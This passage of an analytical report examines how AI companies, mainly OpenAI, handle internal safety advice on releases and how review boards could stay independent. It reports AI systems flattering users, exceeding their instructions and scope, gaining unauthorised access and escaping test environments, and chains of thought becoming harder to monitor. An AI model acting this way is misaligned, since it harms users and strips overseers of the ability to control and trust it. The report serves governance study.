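*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book extract by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, reports that in the winter of 2022 Altman told OpenAI's board that the joint committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" improvements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, another director, later learned that it had approved only one. If Hagey's sources are right, the directors could not rely on the chief executive to tell them what their own safety reviewers had concluded.

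The directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he soon returned. The India test explains only part of their distrust, since they had several other complaints. McCauley, who resigned after Altman returned, later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to the Piedmont Exedra.

In the same trial, Musk's lawyer argued that Altman had released a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, a former law school dean whom Musk's side paid to testify, said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was judging the lawyer's account of events, so his testimony doesn't show that the account was true.

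### A week to test GPT-4o

GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply the Preparedness Framework. Three people told The Washington Post, in an article carried by the Sun Journal, that safety staff felt pressed to finish their tests by a launch date the company's leaders had set. OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said.

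A member of the preparedness team, also anonymous, told the Post that the tests had taken one week and that the timing was "squeezed", but he thought a week was enough. The team had rehearsed and had evaluators waiting in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. He had also agreed with the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of the model that the team had already tested.

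The fallback was a good idea because a bad result would have meant launching a slightly weaker product instead of losing the whole launch. That gave everyone less reason to explain a bad result away. But it did not give the Safety Advisory Group more time to study the results, and the team had to warn the group that its time would be limited. The people running the tests belonged to a dedicated safety team, separate from the product, but had no control over the schedule.

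Nobody has shown that the hurried tests missed a danger, and the staff who complained had expected the model to pass. A week may be plenty of time to test a model that is far below every threshold, but OpenAI's leaders chose the release date before they knew whether theirs was. If it had been close to a threshold, a week might have been much too short.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners" and had held back some multimedia features for further safety work. She said it would allow more time in future. Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on AI's long-term dangers, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then spread his team's work across other groups.

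Rosie Campbell, who worked on another safety team, told the jury in Musk's case that she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would dissolve her team too. The company gave the team's members a chance to find other jobs there, but she left. Separate safety teams are vulnerable to closure because a company can still ship its next product on time without them, which would be much harder without the engineers who build the model.

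### The update that testers thought was slightly off

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began sending ChatGPT users an updated GPT-4o that flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company withdrew the update four days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually candid account of how the company came to release it.

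OpenAI had checked the model with automated tests, hands-on sessions by experienced staff, safety tests and an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions. The automated results generally looked good, and the users liked the model. But some of the expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They mostly worried about its tone and style, and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI's researchers had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but nobody had added a test for it to the release process.

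The company then had to decide whether to hold back the update based on the testers' impressions alone. It released the update and has since described that decision as "the wrong call". It did not name the person or committee responsible.

The favourable numbers were weaker evidence than they looked. During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and the A/B test used the same ratings. The company was therefore checking the model partly with the signal that had probably helped to make it worse. The coding assistant's engineers made the same mistake with their filter.

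According to OpenAI, the testers were experienced model designers, which makes them closer to advisers who share responsibility than to separate ones. As defenders of shared responsibility would expect, they noticed something the measurements had not shown. Those defenders also expect colleagues to listen to such advisers, but here the decision-makers favored the measurements over the testers' judgment.

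Part of the trouble was that the advice was vague, and a manager can do little with "slightly off". If a tester had written that there was a 40% chance of having to withdraw the update within a month, and suggested checking how often the updated model praised bad decisions, her warning would have been harder to outweigh.

OpenAI wrote its account after the update had failed, when the testers' doubts naturally looked more significant. Suppose testers feel uneasy about four of every ten updates, including the only bad one. A manager who heeded every warning would delay three good updates to stop the bad one. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in the previous year, but did not report how often its testers had been uneasy about them.

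Afterwards, the company promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B test looks good and the evidence of a problem is an expert's impression. Until then, it had used its tests of deception and hallucination more to track progress than to stop releases.

### The limited release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cyber capability on 1 September 2026 and began releasing it to selected organisations two days later. The company reserved the model's most powerful cyber functions for a small group of testers, and trained and filtered the ordinary version to refuse advanced cyber requests. Constantin (2026) reported in *Microsoft tells court Copilot rarely copies books* that by 4 September Microsoft was offering Astra through Foundry, its service for businesses that build on AI models. By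 then, the release was limited more in what the model would do than in who could buy it.

This kind of restricted release lets a safety adviser recommend something other than full release or no release. Like shipping the coding assistant without browsing, it gives most customers most of the product. But the restriction works only as well as the safeguards that enforce it, so the adviser has to keep testing them after launch.

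OpenAI's safety staff had another worry about Astra that limits on hacking do not address. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and researchers read these steps to catch misbehavior. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, investigated why the chains of thought of Astra-class models had become less useful for this purpose. He says he had been warning for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents.

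On 1 September the technology news site The Information claimed that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a republished Wall Street Journal article, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused" but was also worried about a race towards models that nobody could monitor. Korbak, a critical researcher, shared that general concern, but this doesn't make Astra's release an override of his advice, because he has not said in public that he advised against it.

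### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, its next version, as planned. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits users set and for telling them what work it had done. The model was more persistent than earlier ones when a task became difficult, and Jain described "a trade off" between that persistence and staying within scope, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

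Beaumont reported for the Associated Press that OpenAI's own researchers had voiced the concerns (*OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). Neither report establishes who made the decision, whether the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, or whether the Safety and Security Committee used its power to halt a release.

Jain's role matters because an operating executive presumably has to help get models ready to ship as well as judge them. On the most favourable reading, an adviser who shared responsibility for releases found a serious fault, had the standing to be heard and stopped a launch without an outsider having to force the company. Jain also gave a specific reason and acknowledged what the model did well, as an adviser who takes the downsides of delay seriously should.

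But Jain was speaking for OpenAI. An executive explaining a company's decision in public has to defend it whether or not it followed the advice, so the statement can't show whether anyone disagreed. Jain also didn't say how often the model exceeded its instructions or what rate would have been acceptable. If OpenAI later says that a successor meets the bar, customers will have no figure to check that claim against. A dated recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, published with the decision, would be better evidence than any department head's statement.

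The fault would also have bothered paying customers, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to wait. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of what the company would do about a model that worked well for customers but endangered other people.

OpenAI made the announcement the day before Altman spoke at its annual conference for software developers, which was an awkward time to have one model fewer to offer. But AI executives met President Trump in Washington on the same day as the speech, and a show of restraint might have been useful there. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before the announcement, after its agents had exceeded their instructions.

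Other companies have given similar accounts of their own decisions. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, while implying that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. A warning is more credible from an executive who wants to launch, but a company delayed by ordinary technical problems may prefer to call the delay a safety measure.

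In July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had gained unauthorised access to other organisations during testing. At the end of August, it announced that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The pause affected internal work, which a review of public releases would not have covered.

### Testing before release, and California's lawsuit

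The July attack on Hugging Face had shown the same gap at OpenAI, because it happened during testing. One of the two models involved was not released to the public, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

OpenAI had rules for using its models inside the company, but people disagreed about when the rules applied. Its framework calls for protections against misaligned behavior, such as deceiving developers or hiding capabilities, when the company uses a model internally on a large scale. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had put these protections in place properly before the attack. Experts had made a similar complaint in February about GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model to reach "High" cyber risk, and OpenAI had replied that the framework did not require the protections in that case. An independent reviewer with authority to interpret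 the rules could have settled the question then, five months before the attack.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, claiming that its conduct is a public nuisance and breaks the state's unfair competition law. He blames the attack on a culture that put growth ahead of safety, and says it was one of 80 known incidents. He also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs that its agents were escaping from their test environments. The Associated Press reports that he wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

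California Attorney General Rob Bonta had subpoenaed OpenAI in September, and his office says the company has not answered detailed questions about the incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. OpenAI says it takes misalignment seriously and has worked constructively with his office. It had already called the attack a "warning shot", which admits that the danger is real and is consistent with its view that every major developer faces the same problem.

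The Los Angeles Times also cites an earlier argument by Altman and Pachocki that the world is safer when many people have access to AI, because more of them can help build defences. An adviser should take that seriously when weighing the harm of delay. But it is a reason to release models, and it doesn't excuse weak containment while a company is testing them.

Nobody has yet proved Bonta's allegations in court. If the case goes ahead, OpenAI may have to hand over records of what its safety staff wrote before July, who read it and how those readers responded. Those records would be more informative about the company's advisers than anything either side has said so far.

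### The dismissal of three safety researchers

By 1 October 2026 OpenAI had dismissed Korbak and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, the outside research group that OpenAI asked to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and on tests of whether models behave as intended. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases. None appears to have been responsible for a product, so they were close to being separate advisers. But nothing suggests they had any formal say over releases.

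The Hindustan Times article gives the fullest account. OpenAI suspected the three of leaking details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages with him to disappear. A week later, the company called all three to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

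OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information". *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* (Financial Express) reproduces a note in which OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described, and that the company has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct with several violations. OpenAI has not disclosed what the violations were, though a spokeswoman said that the company had not approved the use of Signal and that this was not the only reason for the firings.

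The researchers say they received no written explanation and never shared confidential information outside the company. Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired because of how he had communicated with METR, and that "talking to METR was my job", as The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports. He also had a professional reason to talk to Greenblatt, whom METR had hired to help with the investigation. Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information.

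Balesni says OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety groups. He says the company had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about a proposal for keeping models monitorable, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. OpenAI told Wang that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it within minutes.

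Documents could settle one disagreement. OpenAI says its policies were clear, while the researchers say the company was still developing its rules for the METR investigation during the work. Somebody with access could read the policies in force in August and check whether OpenAI treated other employees who used Signal the same way. For now, both public accounts are incomplete, because OpenAI won't describe the main breach and the researchers' open letter did not mention the disappearing messages. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who commented believed the researchers. Few of those outsiders can have seen the evidence, however.

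Korbak, Wang and Balesni sent their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside assessors, to avoid developments that make frontier models harder to monitor, and to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups. They feared that the company would use their dismissal as a reason to cut METR's access.

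OpenAI's research leaders replied that they supported outside assessment and agreed that the whole industry should commit to keeping models monitorable. OpenAI's November agreements with four embedded evaluators suggest that it has not abandoned outside assessment, regardless of how much access it eventually gives them.

The dismissals could discourage other staff even if OpenAI acted in good faith. An employee who can't tell which of several actions got three colleagues fired may avoid all of them, including the ones the company wants to encourage. Korbak says former colleagues have told the three that they are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outsiders. He is not a neutral witness. OpenAI could reduce any such fear by publishing the rule it applied, without the details of the case.

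The three had no product to ship, but this did not protect them. Korbak says OpenAI's own head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him. Mia Glaese, the vice president for research and safety, had wanted to keep OpenAI's intellectual property from METR, while Korbak argued internally that METR would not get enough access. Both concerns were legitimate. But a manager responsible for research as well as safety has to weigh commercial secrets against what an investigator needs to see, and the safety staff below her have to accept her decision. The Safety and Security Committee would be better placed to judge such a dispute, since it can read confidential files and did not dismiss anyone.

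### What these cases can support

| Episode | What advisers held | Their position | Who decided | What followed | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in India | OpenAI reportedly advised against the test | Joint company board | Microsoft | OpenAI's directors heard informally | Microsoft confirmed the test; insiders report the bypass |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Some staff called the testing rushed; a team member thought it sufficient | Separate testers | OpenAI's leaders | Launch on schedule; promise of more time | Anonymous staff; OpenAI's reply |
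| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Behaviour felt slightly off | Probably shared responsibility | OpenAI, no person named | Withdrawal after four days | OpenAI's admission |
| GPT-6 Astra | Some staff worried about monitoring | Apparently separate | OpenAI | Release with limits on cyber functions | Company statements; former staff |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Too willing to exceed its instructions | Shared responsibility, in Jain's case | OpenAI, no person named | Release withheld | Company statement |
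| Meta's Muse model | Safety and security concerns | Unclear | Meta | Release delayed | Company statement |
| Anthropic's training | Riskier environments needed a pause | Unclear | Anthropic | Pause of several weeks | Company statement |
| Dismissals at OpenAI | Models were becoming harder to monitor | Apparently separate | OpenAI | Letter to oversight bodies | Reasons disputed |

The table includes only episodes that somebody leaked, litigated or chose to announce, so counting its rows can't show whether companies usually ignore their separate advisers. Suppose executives override ten separate advisers and ten who share responsibility. Because the separate advisers put their objections in writing, four of their cases become public, compared with only one from the other group, most of whom objected in conversation. An outsider would think that executives override separate advisers four times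 as often, when they actually override both groups equally.

Successful safety advice goes unseen in AI release decisions, as it does in accident inquiries. If an engineer persuades her team to drop a dangerous feature months before launch, nobody records it as a safety decision, and sharing responsibility for safety gets no credit. Separate reviewers' successes also go unseen. The two delays that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee requested became public only because Elon Musk sued the company and the committee's chairman had to testify.

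## How can an internal review board be designed to stay independent and informed?

An internal review board is a standing group that examines the evidence on an AI system before the company puts it into use and advises the release authority. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is one example. Rules that make such a board more independent often leave it less informed. For instance, a ban on product engineers keeps out people who have a stake in the launch, but it also excludes their knowledge of which tests were rushed.

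### What the main proposals would create

Schuett wants internal auditors at AI companies to ask how staff chose which tests to run, sit in on discussions of the results and challenge biased interpretations. They could also hear confidential complaints, for example from an engineer whose manager had threatened to fire her for opposing a release. They would not approve or refuse releases. Schuett acknowledges that nobody has yet developed audit methods for frontier AI, and he does not specify what the auditors would do from day to day.

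In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) describe three things internal auditors could examine: the model itself, the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring), and the company's governance, including who may approve a release and who may override advice. Governance audits cost the least, and their findings stay valid the longest. But a company's protections can fail even when its paperwork is in order. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, had written procedures for handling risk but left known weaknesses in its software unrepaired, and hackers exploited them in 2017.

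Audits are also slow. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at about 110 days. Auditors in most industries review high-risk areas once a year, so each review would cover about three releases. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, or nearly half the gap. An audit team can therefore correct a review board's methods, but it will often be too late to affect a particular release. Gomez and colleagues leave open how best to staff the team and how to adapt audit methods to controls that exist only in AI.

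An ethics board could review individual releases. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) compare boards inside the company with boards that are separate legal entities. An internal board gets information more easily because its members know the company and its people, but management can disband it. An external board can sign a contract with the company that makes the board's decisions binding. However, it would take longer to understand the company, and Schuett et al. expect few companies to accept such a strong commitment. Even with a binding contract, the company could still release a system against the board's decision, and the worst legal consequence would be liability for breaking the contract.

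Caputo would instead protect the safety teams that companies already have, the way American law protects independent agencies such as the Federal Reserve. But he doubts that internal rules can be enough, because OpenAI's directors had the power to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023 and still could not keep him out. He thinks outside regulation would remain necessary.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, proposes two bodies in *AI Behind Closed Doors*. An internal deployment team would restrict access to a model, test it before staff could use it, and write a technical report. An oversight board would read the report and decide whether the company could use the model internally, who could use it, and for what. Its members could be outside experts or, for models that affect national security, government officials.

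Under Apollo's plan, the deployment team would share some responsibility for the system, because it would build restrictions and also report on them. The overseeing board would be part of the authority that releases systems for internal use. Apollo calls the plan a first prototype, and it covers only highly advanced systems and two dangers, loss of control over AI and an undetected build-up of power. Apollo also warns that an outside board may fail if others can disband or overrule it.

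A company could combine these proposals by giving its reviewers Caputo's protections, letting a board like Apollo's decide on internal use, and having Schuett's auditors check both. But then several groups would ask the same engineers for the same logs. Schuett warns that uncoordinated reports can also wear out the directors who have to read them, a problem auditors call "assurance fatigue".

### Choosing members and removing them

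A review board may hesitate to oppose a chief executive who appointed all its members. Caputo proposes that the company's directors confirm each appointment, so that they can refuse a weak or compliant candidate. This takes longer, though, and part-time directors may not know which engineers are good.

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier suggest that a special committee could choose the first members, who would then choose their successors. This prevents the company from gradually filling the board with its allies. The members could end up all thinking alike, but the company might limit that risk by letting its directors fill a minority of seats. The first appointments matter most. Google's outside AI council collapsed after the company appointed two controversial members and staff petitioned to remove them.

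The same three propose that removing a member should require a special majority and a special reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct. Nobody should be able to remove a member for the substance of a decision. This rule protects members who give unwelcome advice, but it also protects members with poor judgement, because an annoyed executive may not be able to tell the two apart.

A company can also cite misconduct to remove someone whose advice it dislikes, or appear to have done so. OpenAI's disputed dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang in 2026 shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether the stated reason is the real one. The rule would work better if a committee of directors heard both sides before the removal took effect. After a serious leak, the company might have to suspend the person's access at once, but it could still wait for the hearing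 before ending the appointment.

Long terms protect members from having to please whoever reappoints them. Governors of the Federal Reserve serve staggered 14-year terms, so no single president can quickly replace them all. Caputo thinks one-year terms gave OpenAI's advisory group little time to build experience. Members of Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on what people may post on Facebook and Instagram, serve three-year terms that can be renewed twice.

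A fourteen-year term would be too long at an AI company, since a member's technical knowledge could be out of date after two or three years. A non-renewable three-year term might be a reasonable compromise. If a board had six members and replaced two each year, a new chief executive who controlled every appointment would need two rounds to choose a majority.

Short terms would also let engineers serve on the board and then go back to building models. These engineers would bring recent knowledge, but they might avoid offending a future manager. Gomez and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period before auditors examine controls they helped to design. A similar break after engineers leave the board, with a guaranteed job elsewhere in the company, would reduce the pressure to please a future manager, but it would keep scarce engineers away from the work they know best.

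### Paying for the work

The Federal Reserve funds itself with interest on government securities, so Congress cannot punish it by cutting its budget. The protected fund that Caputo proposes would similarly let reviewers at an AI company oppose a launch without worrying that they would lose their jobs if sales fell.

A fixed fund for testing would shrink relative to training, a weakness that Caputo does not discuss. Gomez and colleagues report that the computing power used in training has grown by a factor of four to five each year. At a factor of four, a constant testing budget would fall to a sixteenth of its original size relative to training within two years. A company could instead promise its reviewers a percentage of its computing power, but their resources would then grow with the company, giving them a stake in its expansion. It may be best to put salaries in a protected fund and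 give the reviewers a percentage of computing power, since people worry more about losing their jobs than about having fewer processors.

How much time members can give also matters. Axon, which makes Tasers and police cameras, paid the members of its AI ethics board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended, and the board held two official meetings a year. Nine of the eleven members later resigned because Axon had announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them.

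A board that meets twice a year can discuss principles but can hardly examine a release. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier think full-time members become crucial when cases are complex and the stakes are high, though they expect such people to be expensive and hard to find. Full-time members also depend more on their board salary than a professor who serves part-time does, so the rules on removal matter more for them.

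### Seeing the raw results

Reviewers need several kinds of information, and the most useful are also the most sensitive. Gomez and colleagues begin with organisation charts and policies, which show how the company intends to work. Written procedures show how staff should apply those policies. Interviews and incident records can show what people do under pressure, and logs and test results show how the model and its safeguards behave.

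Without the interviews and incident records, a reviewer can judge whether a safeguard looks sensible but not whether staff use it. She also needs the technical records to assess the model properly. Gomez and colleagues say that auditors who lack this evidence should offer only limited assurance and explain what they could not check. A review board could follow the same rule. If its members were not allowed to see the logs, they would disclose that alongside any finding of no serious risk.

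Wider access gives thieves and spies more ways to steal a model or learn how to defeat its safeguards. A company can reduce that danger with secure rooms, monitored sessions and access that expires. OpenAI allowed Apollo Research to read the private reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models for a limited time and at a limited rate. Giving similar access to employees who already work inside the company's security systems should be easier.

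If reviewers can read every message, engineers may become less candid and stop telling colleagues in writing that a fix is fragile. A company could give reviewers permanent access to test logs but require a stated reason before they read private messages. That would protect ordinary conversation, but reviewers might not know which messages to ask for.

### Starting early enough

Apollo would have the review begin before staff use the model. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for AI companies, starts earlier, with light, perhaps automatic, tests whenever the computing power behind a model doubles. It also includes further tests before new teams get access or the model receives new tools, and a full assessment before the company sells the model.

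Reviewers who start early can find problems while they are easy to fix, and can examine dangers that arise inside the company. But they will spend some time on versions that never reach a customer, and they may become attached to a design they helped improve. A reviewer who persuaded the engineers to add a filter in January may be slow to admit in March that it doesn't work. Having one member join only at the end would help, though that member would have more to learn in less time.

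### Writing down advice and dissent

The board should have to write its advice before the release decision, so that it can't adjust the advice afterwards. Each member should also write down an estimate before hearing the others', because members may otherwise adopt the most senior person's number. This takes only a few minutes per member, but the record could later be used against the company in court. If members had put the chance of a serious accident at 20% and the company released the model anyway, lawyers for the victims would quote that figure. Members who expect this may write "some concern remains" instead of a number. The company's lawyers may want to soften the estimates for the same reason, so they should not be able to edit them.

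Schuett, Reuel and Carlier warn that a board may be unable to act if its voting rules require too large a majority or too many members present. If the board can't act, a release that needs its approval is delayed, but a release that goes ahead unless the board objects is let through. The board should also be able to call its own emergency meetings. Otherwise, the company could avoid an objection by not scheduling a meeting.

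A dissenting member should write her own account, as members of America's Joint Chiefs of Staff may. The release authority can then read her reasons directly instead of the chair's summary of them. This makes the report longer, and readers will soon ignore a member who dissents every time. Staff outside the board may also have relevant information. Under METR's template, they can comment anonymously on the findings of independent assessors, which also go to the directors.

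### Reaching the directors

Reviewers with direct access to the board can still raise concerns that an executive has ignored. Under METR's template, a board committee or another independent body meets at least quarterly to oversee the company's risk assessment, and takes serious concerns to the full board without going through the chief executive. Few companies promise anything similar. In the comparison by Stelling and colleagues, only OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored above 25% for having a board committee responsible for AI risk.

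Staff below the head of the review board should also be able to contact the directors. Caputo points out that under OpenAI's original arrangement, the testers reported to the Safety Advisory Group, which could decide that a danger they had found was not real. A tester who could also write to a director could contest that decision. But directors with other jobs cannot read every complaint, and executives may confide less in a reviewer who can bypass them. A company might therefore limit direct appeals to disagreements about whether a release would cause serious harm.

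### What an override should require

The weakest rule lets the executive who approves releases ignore the board's advice without explanation. A stronger rule requires written reasons, including which evidence the executive disputes and what they think the risk is. Writing this takes an hour and gives auditors a record to check. The rule won't stop a confident or reckless executive, but it makes it harder for them to claim later that nobody warned them.

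A company could go further and require the directors' consent. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier give the example of a contract that lets the directors override an ethics board's binding decision only by the same voting majority as the board had. A nearly unanimous board would then be harder to overrule than a divided one. Members might hide their disagreements to make their decision harder to overrule, as the Joint Chiefs did. The company would need to keep each member's original estimate so the directors could see whether the agreement was real.

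Getting the directors' consent also takes time. Without a deadline, the chief executive may miss a launch date because two directors are travelling. If silence counts as consent, the chief executive may send the papers on a Friday night, when the directors are less likely to respond. The company can avoid both problems by setting a short deadline and requiring an explicit answer from each director, provided it has warned them that the decision is coming.

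### What European and Californian rules require

Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its eighth commitment covers internal responsibility for "systemic" risks, or risks of large-scale harm. According to Gomez and colleagues, signatories must define, assign and document responsibility for checking how they identify and control these risks, and must report the results to the directors or an equivalent body. Each company can choose who does the checking and how to organise it.

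METR's template shows one way to comply with the Code. The head of research or product owns the risk. A chief risk officer monitors it and must not also run research or product development. The head of internal audit is independent of the executives and reports to the directors. This structure resembles the three lines model. The template combines duties from the Code with other good practices. METR says that it may not fully comply with the Code and is not METR's view of an ideal framework.

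The risk officer in the template is a separate adviser because she has no product to ship. But she is still an executive, and her role doesn't prevent the chief executive from choosing her, setting her pay and approving the release himself. The Code also requires the company to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, explaining why the company considers the risks acceptable and how it decided to proceed. This allows someone outside the company to examine the reasoning, but the company could meet the requirement by describing a decision its chief executive made alone.

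California's SB 53 relies mostly on disclosure. A large developer has to send the state summaries of internal risk and publish a framework describing its approach to matters such as risk thresholds, protections and the use of outside assessors. None of the clauses METR cites requires the people who assess a model to be separate from those who release it.

On these readings, neither set of rules requires an adviser to be independent of the release authority. SB 53 could still help enforce independence where a company has promised it. For example, a company that wrote Caputo's protection from dismissal into its published framework might be fined for ignoring it. The risk of a fine also gives cautious lawyers a reason to leave such promises out.

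### A fictional release from start to finish

Suppose the company behind the coding assistant builds a version that works overnight without supervision and can install software on customers' servers. Five full-time reviewers advise the chief executive, who is the release authority. He can override them only if the share of directors who agree with him is at least as large as the share of reviewers who backed the advice.

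On 11 January 2027, the company's engineers ask to use the model for their own work. The rules count staff use as a release, so the reviewers see the model two months before the planned launch. They allow 40 engineers to use it on computers that hold no passwords.

On 25 January, before the main tests, the reviewers and the product team agree on how to interpret the results. If attackers can hijack the assistant in at least 0.5% of attempts, a person will have to approve each installation. The figure is somewhat arbitrary, as the product team says, but nobody can choose it to suit the results because they aren't known yet.

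The product team reports on 15 February that attackers succeeded in 4 of 2,000 attempts, or 0.2%. One reviewer reads the raw logs and finds that in 1,500 of those attempts the assistant crashed before it reached the attacker's instructions. Only the other 500 tested the assistant, so the correct rate is 4 in 500, or 0.8%. The team made an honest mistake, and the reviewers would have missed it if they had seen only the summary.

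On 1 March each reviewer writes down the chance that, within 60 days of a full launch, an attacker will use the assistant to break into a customer's network. Their answers are 4%, 5%, 6%, 8% and 25%. The product team's estimate is 2%. The reviewer who wrote 25% used to work in computer security, and she expects the first attacker who finds a reliable method to sell it. The others think the company would block the method before it spread.

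Four reviewers recommend launching with human approval for installations. The fifth writes her own dissent, asking for three more weeks to test the assistant against attackers who change their methods as they learn. If the chair had reported only the middle estimate of 6%, the chief executive would not have known that the reviewers disagreed about how quickly attackers share what they find.

The reviewers submit their advice to the chief executive and the directors on 2 March, and nobody can edit it after that. Two days later, the chief executive rejects it. Customers want the assistant to work while they sleep, he writes, and a competitor will launch a similar product the following week. He puts the risk at 3% because many customers run the assistant on servers isolated from the rest of their networks. The reviewers did not know this. Because he has to explain his decision, he shares a fact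 he might otherwise have kept to himself.

Four of the five reviewers (80%) backed the advice, so six of the seven directors have to support the override. On 8 March, only five directors will accept a full launch. The chief executive then proposes releasing the assistant to 500 customers with isolated servers, still without human approval for installations, and six directors agree. The reviewers make new forecasts because their old ones were for a different release. Four now forecast 1%, and the dissenter forecasts 6%.

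The company launches on 10 March, eight days after it received the advice. By 9 May nobody has reported a break-in. That outcome was likely whether the chance of a break-in was 1% or 6%, so it doesn't show who was right. The company adds the forecasts to its records and will need many more before it can compare its reviewers.

In June the internal auditors check whether everyone followed the procedure. They find that 300 engineers, not 40, have been using the model internally, and that some of their computers hold customers' passwords. Managers added people a few at a time without asking the reviewers. The chief executive and seven directors examined the override closely, but a larger risk came from a permission that nobody disputed.

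### Should the reviewers have a veto?

A veto would have given the five reviewers more influence in March. The chief executive would have needed their agreement, so he would have told them about the isolated servers before they voted. Managers have a strong reason to answer questions from people who can stop them, although engineers lower down may become more guarded.

Giving a reviewer a veto can distort her risk estimates. If her role is only advisory and she believes the risk is 6%, she can report 6% and leave the decision to the chief executive. If she has a veto, that estimate might stop a product that hundreds of colleagues have worked on for a year, so she might report 3% to avoid the argument or 15% to justify stopping the launch. She would also face pressure that would otherwise fall on the chief executive, who could tell disappointed customers that the decision was out of his hands.

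Reviewers would also be responsible for the systems they approved. If somebody reported a break-in a month after release, the reviewers would have to judge whether their own decision had been a mistake. An adviser who had recommended a safer version would find it easier to call for the system's withdrawal.

Under Apollo's arrangement, the deployment team tests the model and reports the risk, and the overseeing board decides whether to approve it. This avoids part of the problem, because the testers can be frank without blocking the model themselves. But the board depends on their report and may not think to ask about the crashed tests.

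A company could also let its reviewers delay a release once, for perhaps ten days, while the directors consider the objection. Executives would have to take the objection seriously, but the reviewers would not make the final decision. Executives might, however, simply wait out the ten days. If the reviewers used the power on every release, the company would start adding ten days to each schedule, and the delay would no longer put pressure on executives.

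The power reviewers need depends partly on whether the company can undo the release. If the coding assistant runs on the company's own servers, the company can switch it off within minutes, so written advice and a demanding override rule may be enough. Schuett points out that a company cannot take back a model once it has published the files needed to run it. The case for a veto is much stronger there because reviewers can no longer do anything if their concerns prove right after the release.

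## Can outside evaluators supply independence that internal reviewers lack?

Even a well-protected internal reviewer works for the company whose release she is judging. An outside evaluator has another employer, so the company's chief executive can't cut his salary or reassign him. But he starts out knowing little about the system, and the company decides how much he will learn.

An outside evaluator who can only send requests to the finished coding assistant can invent new attacks, and may find that the password filter stops fewer of them than the engineers believed. The evaluator is unlikely to discover that the engineers tuned the filter on their own test attacks, or that hundreds of staff are using the model on computers full of passwords. An evaluator who worked in the company's office, with the test logs and permission to talk to engineers, could learn both within a week. But that evaluator's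 independence could weaken, because they would get to know the engineers and the company could end their access at any time.

### From outside tests to embedded evaluation

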